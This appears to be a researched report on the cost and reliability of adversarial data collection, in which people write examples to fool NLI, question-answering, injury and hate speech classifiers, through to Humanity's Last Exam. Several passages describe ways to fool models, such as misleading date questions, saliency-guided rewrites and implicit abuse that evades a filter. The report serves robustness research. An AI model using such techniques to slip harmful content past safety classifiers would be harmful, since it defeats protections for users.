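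In the sample of 300, the main expert flagged 8 labels as wrong and the second expert flagged 17, or 5.7%. Their published rate of agreement implies that only about three of these were the same, so together they flagged around 22 different labels, or 7%. This suggests that many of the disputed examples are borderline, and that the share of bad labels depends a lot on who checks them.

The 97% may be optimistic for other reasons too. The experts knew the assigned label, because they were classifying the reasoning that leads to it, and may have been inclined to accept it. Two of the study's three authors, Williams and Kiela, had also helped create *Adversarial NLI*. The figure also does not include examples that the expert considered ambiguous, which made up about another 3% to 5%.

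Whether some labels are correct depends on the date. One passage describes a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film of the same name that it remade. In 2019, a writer stated that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and two validators agreed. The statement was true then but is false now, so a model that used the current date would be marked wrong.

Checks on other inference datasets have found more problems, though they used different methods. *Lost in Inference*, by Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), draws on a project that collected 100 new labels per example for samples of about 1,500 examples from each of three datasets. The most common new label differed from the original for 32% of the MultiNLI examples, 25% of the SNLI examples and 11% of the examples from a dataset about plausible explanations. The samples may not be typical of the full datasets, and none came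 from *Adversarial NLI*. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected 8.4% of the labels in FOLIO, an inference dataset based on formal logic, where software can help check whether a conclusion follows.

Madaan and colleagues also looked at 40 MultiNLI examples where the answer from a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, differed from the official label, and found some ambiguity in every one. MultiNLI is not adversarial, but the result shows that once a model makes few clear mistakes, a mismatch with the official label may be weak evidence of an error.

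In the visual project, ten people supplied reference answers for each question and could also mark it unanswerable. Always replying "unanswerable" scored about 9% on questions that didn't call for a number or a yes or no, so quite a few unclear questions had passed validation. But when Sheng and colleagues ran the target model on questions where all ten people agreed, it scored only about 0.1%, so nearly all of those were real model errors.

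In *Adversarial NLI*, wrongly kept examples only modestly raise the number of examples needed for each sound one. If 2.6% of the validated labels are wrong, that number rises from 10.5 to 10.8. If the second expert's figure of 5.7% is right, it rises to 11.1.

Wrongly rejected examples could matter more, but Williams and colleagues examined only examples that had passed. About 9% of all examples in *Adversarial NLI* were apparent successes that did not pass. If a quarter of these were sound, writers would have found a real model error about once every 8.5 examples instead of every 10.5. Having an expert review a random sample of the rejected examples would be a cheap way to estimate how many were sound.

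Asking validators for their reasons can help separate mistakes from legitimate differences in interpretation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they chose for 500 MultiNLI examples, then judge whether each label and its explanation made sense. This took 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgments, or about four explanations and 15 judgments per example. Because it takes so much work, this method is better suited to auditing a sample than to checking every apparent fooling example.

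## Cost compared with ordinary annotation

Kiela and colleagues report that an ordinary inference example cost about $0.50 to write and check in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI, while the average for *Adversarial NLI* was closer to $1.00. They got all three prices from personal communications with the people who built the datasets, and they don't break them down. The *Adversarial NLI* price is one and a half to two times the other two, but the three prices don't cover the same work, and the $1.00 may not be the cost of a validated fooling example.

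### What each price covers

The two ordinary prices, which apply to the 20,000 SNLI examples and 40,000 MultiNLI examples in the development and test sets, are fairly clear. Each covers one written sentence and four judgments. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had four people label each of these SNLI examples in addition to the writer, and a label became official if at least three of the five matched. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) did the same for MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

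The official label matched the writer's for about 91% of the checked SNLI examples and 93% of those in MultiNLI. If we count only matching examples, as *Adversarial NLI* does for its fooling examples, the price per ordinary example rises slightly, to about $0.55 for SNLI and $0.69 for MultiNLI.

The $1.00 is harder to interpret because it could be an average over all 169,265 examples the project collected, the roughly 31,000 that appeared to fool the model, or the roughly 16,000 that validators confirmed.

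The table below shows the cost per validated fooling example in each case. As a plausibility check, the last column divides the implied total by 2,350 hours, roughly the time 169,265 attempts take at 50 seconds each.

| If $1.00 is the cost per | Cost per validated fooling example | Implied total | Total per hour of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated fooling example | $1.00 | $16,000 | $7 |
| Apparent fooling example | $1.95 | $31,000 | $13 |
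| Collected example | $10.50 | $169,000 | $72 |

With the doubtful 33.24% error rate from Dynabench, the last figure would fall to about $3, but the proper upper bound is $10.50, based on the rate from the three published rounds.

The upper bound of $10.50 is probably far too high, because it implies the project spent $72 for every hour of writing. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, aimed to pay crowd workers about $15 an hour. At that wage, the nearly nine minutes of writing behind each validated fooling example would cost about $2.20, before checking and bonuses. This is only a rough check, since Nie and colleagues raised their pay as the rounds got harder and may have paid a very different wage. Still, a true cost of a few dollars seems much more likely than $10.50.

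Some of the difference between the datasets comes from reading time rather than the difficulty of fooling a model. The average premise has about 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI, while passages in *Adversarial NLI* average more than 50. Annotators for SNLI and MultiNLI also wrote three sentences for each premise, one per label, so they could spread the reading over three examples.

Ordinary annotation can be expensive too. The questions about long texts in *QuALITY* (2021) cost $2.10 each, about four times the price of an SNLI example, although the writers had no model to fool. They earned a bonus for sound questions that most people got wrong under a time limit. Because prices differ this much between tasks, a fair comparison of adversarial and ordinary annotation has to use the same task for both.

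### The cost of checking

Nie and colleagues point out that ordinary examples should probably be checked too, in which case checking is not an extra cost of the adversarial method.

Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 statements in each of three settings. Writers worked with no model, against a fixed model, or against a model that was retrained after every round. All the statements went through the same checks, and 7,684 passed with no model, 7,102 with the fixed model and 6,911 with the retrained one. If every statement cost the same to write and check, each one that passed would cost about 8% more with the fixed model than with no model, and 11% more with the retrained one. Bonuses for fooling the model would widen the gap.

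*Adversarial NLI* paid for about half a validation judgment per collected example, while the ordinary datasets SNLI and MultiNLI paid for four per checked example in their test sets.

### Errors in ordinary data

Some ordinary examples also fool a model by chance, so a project could run the target model on an ordinary dataset and keep its mistakes. The kind of model that writers faced in round 2 of *Adversarial NLI* scored 92.8% on SNLI and about 91% on MultiNLI. Dividing the price of a checked example by the model's error rate gives about $7 per error for either dataset.

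The price of $7 per error is within the range of $1.00 to $10.50 for *Adversarial NLI*, so these prices alone can't show which method finds errors more cheaply. Some of the $7 errors are also probably not real model errors. Madaan and colleagues found some ambiguity in all 40 of the MultiNLI disagreements they examined, although they used a much stronger model. If half of the apparent errors were disputes over labels, each real error would cost about $14.

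### A randomized comparison

Nie and colleagues suggested that future work compare the cost and time of adversarial and ordinary annotation in detail. *Models in the Loop* does this for extractive question answering. The study randomly assigned writers to one method or the other and paid both groups the same base rate, with a bonus for adversarial writers who fooled the model. Because three people checked every question in both groups, the study could also count the ordinary questions that happened to fool the model.

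| | Ordinary writers | Adversarial writers |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 57.2 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| Validated model error rate | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| Questions per validated fooling example (calculated) | 159 | 54 |
| Published time per validated fooling example | 11,537 seconds | 4,863 seconds |

Adversarial writers spent about 7.5% longer than ordinary writers on a typical question, but their questions were almost three times as likely to produce a validated error. As a result, they took about 81 minutes per validated fooling example, compared with 3 hours and 12 minutes for ordinary writers.

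The adversarial method can therefore cost more per example but less per model error. It is cheaper per error whenever it raises the success rate by a larger factor than the cost per question. Suppose an ordinary question costs $0.20 and an adversarial one costs $0.30. At the error rates in the table, a validated error would cost about $32 with ordinary writers and $16 with adversarial ones. A team that only wants 10,000 questions would still pay less with ordinary writers, $2,000 instead of $3,000.

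The published times per validated fooling example are longer than the median times and error rates imply, probably because the study calculated them from mean times. A misprint is unlikely because the gap appears in all twenty of the study's settings, ranging from 24% to 47%.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, reports average times of 85 to 113 seconds per question for adversarial writing.

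If *Models in the Loop* used means, an ordinary question took about 73 seconds and an adversarial one about 90, so adversarial questions take about 24% longer on average, rather than 7.5%. The 24% figure is more realistic for a budget, but the increase is still small compared with a threefold rise in the error rate.

At error rates this low, chance could strongly affect the comparison. With 2,000 questions in each group, for example, ordinary writers would find only about 13 validated errors and adversarial writers about 37. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the adversarial rate to the ordinary rate would run from about 1.6 to 5.6. At the low end, adversarial writing would still be cheaper per error, but only modestly. The uncertainty would be greater if a few skilled writers found most of the errors.

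The published times also seem to leave out the validators' time. With three judgments on every question, each validated fooling example requires about 476 judgments in the ordinary group and 161 in the adversarial group. If a judgment takes 20 seconds, that adds more than two and a half hours to the ordinary figure and almost an hour to the adversarial one. Checking only the questions that the model appeared to get wrong would avoid most of this work in both groups.

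The figures also depend heavily on whether writers have software help. In other settings of the same study, software suggested questions that writers could use, edit or reject. In the best of these settings, the time per validated fooling example fell to 668 seconds (about 11 minutes), about a seventh of the time adversarial writers needed without suggestions. This difference is much bigger than the one between adversarial and ordinary writing.

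### A second comparison, in dollars

Sugawara and colleagues also randomly assigned writers to groups and had them write multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources. Each group wrote 2,170 questions at $2.00 each, and adversarial writers earned another $1.00 for each question that fooled the target model. After three attempts, they could submit a question even if none had fooled the model.

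Checkers earned $2.00 for every five questions, or $0.40 per judgment. Sugawara and colleagues collected five judgments on each question, using two to decide whether it was valid and the other three to measure human performance. A question counted as valid if at least one of the two checkers chose the writer's answer, which is a lenient standard.

The table uses these figures to calculate the cost per validated fooling example for each group. It counts two judgments per question and assumes that the model was equally likely to get valid and invalid questions wrong.

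| | Ordinary writers | Adversarial writers |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average bonus | none | $0.73 |
| Two judgments | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| **Cost per submitted question** | **$2.80** | **$3.53** |
| Share of questions that were valid | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| Share of valid questions the target model got wrong | 27.6% | 72.9% |
| **Cost per validated fooling example** | **$11.03** | **$5.46** |

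The pattern is the same as in *Models in the Loop*. An adversarial question cost about 26% more than an ordinary one, but each validated error cost half as much as with ordinary writers. If validation requires both checkers to choose the writer's answer, the cost per validated error rises to about $17 for ordinary writers and $8 for adversarial ones.

Ordinary writers fooled the model far more often in Sugawara and colleagues' study than in *Models in the Loop*, so the two studies' absolute costs are not comparable. Sugawara and colleagues selected their writers partly for their ability to write challenging questions and asked all of them to do so. The target model was also fairly weak at this kind of task, scoring 72.3% on an existing set of school exam questions.

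Adversarial collection saves less if the buyer wants examples that also fool other models. Sugawara and colleagues tested the questions on DeBERTa, a model the writers had never faced. It got 12.8% of the valid ordinary questions wrong and 26.2% of the valid adversarial ones. Each error therefore cost about $24 with ordinary questions and $15 with adversarial ones, so the saving shrinks from about half to a little over a third.

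The adversarial figures also leave out some unpaid effort. A writer who needed three attempts earned the same base pay as one who needed only one, so adversarial writers may have earned less than the intended $15 an hour. If a project raised their base pay to $3.00 to make up for this, a validated fooling example would cost about $7.00, still well below the ordinary figure.

Kaushik and colleagues also gave both groups the same base pay and offered a bonus of only $0.15 per fooling question, so the adversarial method could add at most $0.15 to what they paid for each question. Comparisons designed this way give little evidence of how much extra pay writers would want for the harder job. They set base pay using the median completion time in pilot studies. If a few jobs took much longer than the rest, as seems to have happened in *Models in the Loop*, the average hourly wage would have been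 lower than the wage calculated from the median.

### Costs left out of published figures

Published costs per example rarely include everything a project spends. Most of the comparisons above count only the pay or time for finished work. Bartolo and colleagues' total of about $27,000 for 36,000 questions is unusual because it also includes the cost of training and qualifying workers.

Recruiting good writers can take a lot of effort. To qualify for the study by Sugawara and colleagues, workers had to answer at least four of five difficult reading questions correctly. Those who passed then wrote two questions each, which the researchers graded on four criteria. Only about the top half went on to the main task. Any pay for these tests, and the researchers' grading time, would come on top of the $5.46 and $11.03.

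Finding reliable validators also costs money. Bowman and colleagues first selected theirs by past approval rates, but found that some were guessing at random. They deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. For MultiNLI, the researchers labeled 1% of the validation examples themselves, about 400, and paid a $1 bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs. With four judgments per example, these bonuses alone would add at most $0.04 to the average cost of an example, or about 6% of the $0.64.

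Pilot studies are another expense. The MultiNLI team tested five versions of its instructions before collecting data, and Kaushik and colleagues and Sugawara and colleagues ran pilots to set pay for workers. A project that copies an existing design can skip some of this work, so it may cost less than the original.

Platform fees are easier to estimate because they are usually a percentage of pay. A 20% commission would raise the cost per validated fooling example in Sugawara and colleagues' study from $5.46 to $6.55 for adversarial writers, and from $11.03 to $13.24 for ordinary ones. *QuALITY* adds 20% on top of its writers' pay, which raises the cost per question from $1.75 to $2.10. The $2.10 appears to exclude checking, because it equals the writers' average earnings plus 20%, divided by ten questions per passage.

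Both methods involve recruitment, pilots and fees, but running a live model is mainly a cost of adversarial collection. The model has to respond within seconds whenever a writer is working, whereas a team looking for errors in ordinary data can run it once at the end. Retraining adds to the cost. Wallace and colleagues updated one of their models after each of twenty rounds, and Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the target model for each of the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. Someone also has to build and maintain the interface.

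The cost of the live model matters most in small projects. In the study by Sugawara and colleagues, adversarial writers produced about 1,400 validated fooling examples for roughly $7,700. At $11.03 each, the same number from ordinary writers would have cost about $15,500. The adversarial method is therefore cheaper only if setting up and running the live model costs less than the $7,800 difference. That would pay for 104 hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour, or about two and a half weeks. A team building its own system could easily spend more than that, but one using an existing platform such as Dynabench might need only a few days.

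## How the cost rises as the target model improves

The cleanest evidence that better models make fooling examples more expensive comes from a randomized trial in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. Crowd workers tried to fool four question-answering models, all versions of RoBERTa that differed mainly in their training data. The weakest was trained only on SQuAD, a large dataset of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages without trying to fool a model. Another was also trained on AdversarialQA, the dataset from *Beat the AI*. The remaining two were trained on both datasets and on synthetic questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia passages.

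The software assigned each worker to a model using a scrambled version of the worker's ID, so workers could not choose a model that was easier to fool. It also did not tell them which model they had. Every worker earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each fooling example that an expert validated. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the models or from chance.

The last three columns below are calculations, and they leave out the cost of the expert's checks.

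| Target model's training data | Questions collected | Validated model error rate | Seconds per question | Questions per validated fooling example | Writing time per validated fooling example | Pay per validated fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 705 | 21.4% | 97.4 | 4.7 | 455 seconds | $1.43 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 798 | 15.5% | 95.9 | 6.5 | 619 seconds | $1.79 |
| Both, plus 1.8 million synthetic questions | 769 | 9.2% | 85.2 | 10.9 | 926 seconds | $2.67 |
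| Both, plus 315,000 synthetic questions | 820 | 6.7% | 112.6 | 14.9 | 1,681 seconds | $3.49 |

Each validated fooling example took 3.7 times as much writing time against the strongest model as against the weakest, but earned writers only 2.4 times as much. This is partly because the bonus stays at $0.50 per success, so only the base pay grows with the number of questions, from $0.93 to $2.99. Writers also spent longer on each question against the strongest model, for no extra pay. Their average pay fell from about $11.35 an hour to $7.47.

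The differences in time per question may be due to chance, since only 30 to 40 people wrote questions for each model. If every question had taken the overall average of 98 seconds, the time per validated fooling example would have risen by a factor of 3.2, from 458 to 1,463 seconds.

The fall in the error rate is much harder to attribute to chance. Writers found about 151 validated errors in the weakest model and 55 in the strongest, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two error rates is 2.4 to 4.3. This interval somewhat understates the uncertainty, because each writer contributed more than 20 questions on average and some writers are better than others at finding errors. The gap between the two strongest models (71 errors and 55) could well be due to chance.

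The time needed per validated fooling example is inversely proportional to the model's error rate, so a given drop in the error rate adds more time when the rate is already low. At 98 seconds per question, the drop from 21.4% to 15.5% adds about three minutes per example. The drop from 9.2% to 6.7% adds almost seven minutes, though it is less than half as large. The 4,863 seconds per success in *Models in the Loop*, where the error rate was only 1.86%, fits the same pattern.

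Test scores are a poor guide to how many questions it takes to get one validated fooling example. On the hardest part of AdversarialQA, adding adversarial training data raised the share of exactly correct answers from 15.8% to 41.7%, while the number of questions needed per validated example rose by only about 40%. Adding 315,000 synthetic questions to the training data then raised the test score by just five points, to 46.7%, but more than doubled the number of questions needed per validated example. This is partly because the test contains questions that writers had used to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, so the weakest model was bound to score badly. Even so, a planner who looked only at the five-point gain would have badly underestimated the budget.

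### Three models and a flat fee

AdversarialQA is an earlier example of the same trend. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF (a 2017 design that predates BERT), then BERT, then RoBERTa. All three had trained on SQuAD, which also supplied the passages. Writers earned a flat $2.00 per job for up to five questions that beat the model.

The last three rows of the table are calculations that assume five successful questions per job. Validation followed the lenient one-of-three rule.

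| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers on SQuAD | 65.5% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Writers' success rate | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per job | 552 seconds | 722 seconds | 686 seconds |
| Share of checked questions that passed validation | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Writing time per validated fooling example | 125 seconds | 169 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Pay per validated fooling example | $0.45 | $0.47 | $0.48 |
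| Writers' average hourly pay | $13.05 | $9.97 | $10.49 |

Writing time per validated fooling example was about a third higher against RoBERTa than against BiDAF, but the project paid only 6% more for that time. Writers bore most of the difference, because their pay fell from about $13 an hour to about $10. To keep pay at $13.05 an hour, Bartolo and colleagues would have had to pay $2.62 per job against BERT and $2.49 against RoBERTa.

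The small rise in the project's own cost comes entirely from the falling survival share, which may not be due to careless writers. Bartolo and colleagues point out that questions become more complex as the model gets stronger, which makes it difficult to tell a bad question from a hard one. Even among test questions that had passed validation, the average word overlap between a randomly chosen validator's answer and the writer's fell from 78.5% for BiDAF to 73.7% for RoBERTa. Some of the questions that failed validation were probably sound, but all three validators got them wrong.

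RoBERTa was slightly harder to beat than BERT, but jobs against it took less time. If the success rate is per attempt, the five successes in a job took about 10.6 attempts against BERT and 11.4 against RoBERTa, while the time per attempt fell from 68 seconds to 60. Practice could explain the faster attempts if many of the same people worked against both models. Bartolo and colleagues do not describe assigning writers at random, so some of the difference may also come from who took part.

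As models improved, the writers' success rate fell much more slowly than the error rate on ordinary questions. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the share of SQuAD answers that were not exactly correct fell from 34.5% to 13.1%, a drop of more than 60%, while the writers' success rate fell by about a quarter. Apparently, people who can see a model's answers and adjust their questions can keep finding mistakes even after those mistakes have become rare in ordinary use.

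The total cost was about $27,000, or $0.75 for each of the 36,000 questions. At $0.40 per question, writers' pay for the published questions would account for about $14,400. The other $12,600 or so had to cover training, qualification, validation and any work that Bartolo and colleagues paid for but discarded. They validated only the 6,000 questions in the development and test sets. If the 30,000 training questions would have passed at the same rates, the total comes to about $0.85 per sound question. Without separate totals for the three models, we can't tell from the $27,000 how the full cost changed as the models improved.

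### Who bears the extra cost

The randomized trial can also show how the same increase in difficulty would affect writers and projects under other pay schemes. The next table compares three schemes that would all pay $1.43 per validated fooling example, or $11.35 an hour, against the weakest model, and shows the results of using each against the strongest model, assuming writers work at the pace they did in the trial.

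| Pay scheme | Project's cost per validated fooling example | Writers' hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $1.43 per validated fooling example | $1.43 | $3.07 |
| $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus | $3.49 | $7.47 |
| Hourly wage of $11.35 | $5.30 | $11.35 |

The trial's payment scheme splits the increase in cost roughly equally between the writers and the project. The writers bear all of it under a flat fee, while the project does under an hourly wage.

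Few people would keep working for $3.07 an hour under the flat fee, so the harder model would still lead to problems such as higher fees, slower collection or more checking.

Raising the bonus is one way to compensate writers, but to keep average pay at $11.35 an hour against the strongest model, the trial would have needed a bonus of about $2.31 instead of $0.50. Nearly half of a writer's income would then depend on rare successes, and an unlucky writer could earn very little. A higher base rate spreads the money more evenly but gives writers less reason to try hard. The synthetic-data trial paid the same base rate for all four models to avoid giving one group a stronger incentive than another. That is sensible for a comparison, but its dollar figures therefore understate what the harder models would cost at equal hourly pay.

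### A classifier that took twice as long to fool

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect on a different task. They trained a classifier to judge whether a sentence added to a short story excerpt introduced an injury to a character. Paid contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed. One successful example never describes an injury directly, but a line of dialogue reveals that a character has only one hand left.

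The study compared four versions of the classifier. The baseline was trained on 166,210 ordinary examples. The later versions used the same amount of training data, but with adversarial examples replacing up to about 11% of it. Each day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a version without telling them which one. Two other contractors then checked each example, and a third settled disagreements.

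Contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's output and suggested replacements. They needed an average of 13 minutes per successful example against the baseline (95% interval 12 to 14) and 26 minutes against the final version (24 to 29). In a smaller experiment without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure could be anywhere from 31 to 67. Ziegler and colleagues divided all the time spent rewriting by the number of successes, so these times include failed attempts but not the time spent checking.

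An ordinary test would not have shown this change. On about 100,000 new examples not written to fool the classifier, 2,447 of which contained injuries, every version missed two or three of the injuries.

The tool offset most of the increase. Fooling the final classifier with the tool took only about six minutes longer than fooling the baseline without it. If a project gives writers better software at the same time as it introduces a better model, the cost per example could therefore barely change, even though the model is much harder to fool.

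The later successes also seem to have been less serious. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each example had fooled, rated ten examples per classifier and found the injuries milder or less certain in the later ones. The worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. One person's ratings of so few examples are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, the cost of finding a serious error more than doubled.

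### Four rounds with trained analysts

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained analysts try to fool a hate speech classifier over four rounds. The analysts wrote about 10,000 entries per round, some hateful and some not, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the new data after each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
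| Model error rate, all entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Error rate on non-hateful entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Error rate on hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Entries per model error (calculated) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The rates here are from the paper's table. Its text swaps the hateful and non-hateful rates for rounds 1 and 4, and only the table's version is consistent with the overall rates.

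The number of entries per model error doubled between rounds 1 and 4. The analysts earned £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, so the project would have paid for the whole increase. The cost per success in pounds cannot be calculated because the paper does not give the total hours.

Much of the drop in the fooling rate after round 1 may come from a change in how entries were written rather than from a better model. From round 2 on, about half of the entries were small label-reversing edits, which the analysts wrote without seeing the model's response. If these edits fooled the model 24% of the time in round 2, for example, the other entries must have fooled it about 45% of the time to produce the overall rate of 34.3%. The rate for entries written with the model's feedback would then have fallen by about ten points, compared with about twenty for the overall rate.

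The edits may also explain why the Dynabench rate for this project, 43.90%, is higher than the 36.6% that Vidgen and colleagues report across all four rounds. Both sources list 41,255 entries, but the Dynabench rate may leave out the edits.

After round 2, the overall decline in the model's error rate came entirely from non-hateful entries. Hateful entries fooled the model slightly more often in round 4 than in round 2, mostly because analysts wrote more implicit abuse, which is harder to detect than open threats or insults. Its share of hateful entries rose from 15% to 29%. With round 2's mix of types, the round 4 error rate on hateful entries would have been about 29%, close to the 29.7% in round 2. For a buyer who mainly wants examples of hate that slips past a filter, the number of attempts needed per example hardly changed over the last three rounds.

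A simpler explanation for the flat overall rate between rounds 3 and 4 is that the target model barely improved. On the round 4 test set, the round 3 model scored 74.8 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure and the round 4 model scored 76.0. On the round 3 test set, the round 4 model scored about a point lower than the round 3 model.

Checking probably took more work in later rounds, even when fooling the model did not. In round 1, one other analyst checked each entry. From round 2 on, three to five people checked each unedited entry that had fooled the model. Their agreement fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The number of entries that needed expert review rose from 760 to 967.

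### What skilled writers change

A competition at the 2022 DADC workshop shows how much the success rate depends on who writes the questions. Each team wrote 100 questions to fool a fixed question-answering model from the synthetic-data study. Romero Diaz and colleagues, three linguists, succeeded with 45 of theirs by their own count. The crowd workers in the randomized trial had a success rate of only 6.7% against the strongest model in that trial.

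The linguists were not much faster per success, however. One linguist working alone needed about 26 minutes for each, compared with 28 for the crowd workers. The linguists spent about 11 minutes on each question and succeeded often, while the crowd workers spent less than two minutes and usually failed. The comparison is rough, because the linguists could skip unpromising passages, outside validators had not yet checked their successes, and the two targets may not have been identical. It still shows that a success rate can be badly misleading without the time spent per question. At equal hourly pay, a success would have cost about the same from either group, but linguists are usually paid more.

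Working in groups increased the combined working time per success. Pairs needed about 46 minutes and groups of three about 74, though the second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only five successes. Pairs had a slightly higher success rate than individuals (19 of 37 questions against 21 of 49), but not by enough to make up for the second person's time. The linguists' estimates of which questions would work agreed only weakly to moderately, which they suspect led to long discussions. In the three-person sessions, they were sometimes tired enough to submit a question without finishing the debate.

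*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team fooled the model with 62% of its questions, measured before the organizers' validation. The team listed linguistic tricks, tested them in pilot experiments, and used the ones that worked best. For example, one passage said that the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935. The model picked the Dixie Tabernacle instead of the Hillsboro Theatre, apparently because the day and month matched.

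Kovatchev and colleagues found that a higher share of questions worked when groups were larger, but they did not measure working time, so this may not contradict the other team's experience. They spent five to ten minutes on each passage, in groups of one to about ten people. For a group of four writing one question per passage, a 62% success rate would mean 32 to 65 minutes of combined working time per success. The figure would be lower if it accounted for the several questions they sometimes wrote for a good passage, and higher if it included the pilot experiments.

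### Separating the model from everything else

A success rate can fall even if the model has not improved, because the texts, writers and checks often change at the same time. The best way to isolate the model's effect is to randomly assign writers to different models over the same period, as the synthetic-data trial and Ziegler and colleagues did. AdversarialQA comes fairly close, because the passages, fee and validation rule stayed the same, but the people and their experience may have differed.

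Projects that collect data in rounds can get similar evidence by keeping an old model running. Wallace and colleagues did this for twenty rounds, and the fooling rate stayed roughly level for the fixed model while it fell for the updated one. A smaller project could randomly assign a tenth of its writers to the previous model in each round. Any change in those writers' success rate would have a cause other than the new model.

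New source texts can raise or lower the cost, and probably explain the slight rise in the fooling rate that Nie and colleagues report for round 3. Kovatchev and colleagues had trouble with short passages that mentioned few people or places, because these gave the model few wrong answers to choose from. Romero Diaz and colleagues succeeded on all four of their science questions but on only eight of their 23 sports questions. These numbers are small, and the linguists also knew more about science, but a project that changed topics could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the model.

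Writers who learn how a model tends to behave need less time for each fooling example, which can hide an improvement in the model. Excluding scoring mistakes, the success rate in Romero Diaz and colleagues' solo sessions rose from zero in the first to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three, although the model did not change. At 11 minutes per question, going from 44% to 61% would cut the time per success from 25 minutes to 18. Vidgen and colleagues say their analysts became more skilled with each round, and argue that the error rate therefore understates how much the model improved. Fatigue, boredom and the replacement of experienced writers with new ones have the opposite effect.

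Stricter validation also raises the cost, even when the model and the writers stay the same, so a comparison between rounds is fair only if the validation rule doesn't change.

A model that scores higher on ordinary questions does not always cost more to fool, even when the texts, pay and checks are the same. Kaushik and colleagues found that writers fooled ELECTRA more often than BERT, although ELECTRA had scored slightly higher beforehand. In the synthetic-data trial, the model trained on 1.8 million synthetic questions did about as well on the AdversarialQA tests as the one trained on 315,000, but writers needed roughly a quarter fewer questions to fool it. That difference may be due to chance, but a project can check before committing its budget by having a few dozen writers try both models for a day.

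## What a validated failure costs when the target is a large language model

A question about a misleading date could fool the question-answering models of 2021. Large language models can correctly answer far more questions than most crowd workers can, so the best-documented recent project used experts instead. It produced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

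*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered a $500,000 prize fund for questions that leading models could not answer. Software tested each submission on several models, and only the questions the models failed went to human reviewers. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. The organizers published 2,500 questions and kept an undisclosed number private.

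The last two columns are calculations.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Prize money per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | | $7 |
| Questions that beat the models | 13,000 | 19% | $38 |
| Public questions | 2,500 | 19% | $200 |

Each public question therefore took about 28 attempts. The share of attempts that beat the models is, by coincidence, almost the same as the fooling rate in *Adversarial NLI*. An HLE question had to beat several models at once, and its writer was usually a specialist.

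Organizers can reject a sound question for being too easy or too similar to another, so the share of questions that passed review is not a survival share in the sense used earlier. Counting the private questions would raise that share. If there were 500 of them, the prize money would be $167 per accepted question.

Most contributors earned much less than the $200 average. The top 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, so at least 78% of the public questions earned no cash. Their writers could become co-authors of the paper instead, which has some value to an academic but isn't included in the cash total.

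The prize fund comes to about $7 per attempt, enough for less than nine minutes of work at $50 an hour. Writing a research-level question and its solution surely takes longer. If each attempt took half an hour, each published question would have taken about 14 hours of writing, worth $700 at that wage. Many attempts were probably reworded versions of earlier ones and took less time, but even at ten minutes each, the work would be worth more than the prize fund.

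Reviewers spent three to five minutes on each question. At that pace, reviewing all 13,000 questions once takes 650 to 1,080 hours, or 16 to 26 minutes per published question. Later audits suggest this was too little review time.

### The price of a sound question

A model's correct answer won't match a wrong answer key, so nearly every question with a wrong key gets past the software. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them got past the software. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. Few reviewers can solve a research-level problem in five minutes, so many of these questions would pass review.

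Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the published answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare answers with the scientific literature. It judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. If the prize money was spread evenly across subjects, that error rate raises the price of a sound biology or chemistry question from $200 to $282.

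Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models tried to reproduce the answer, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired another 1,143, and classified the remaining 689 as uncertain.

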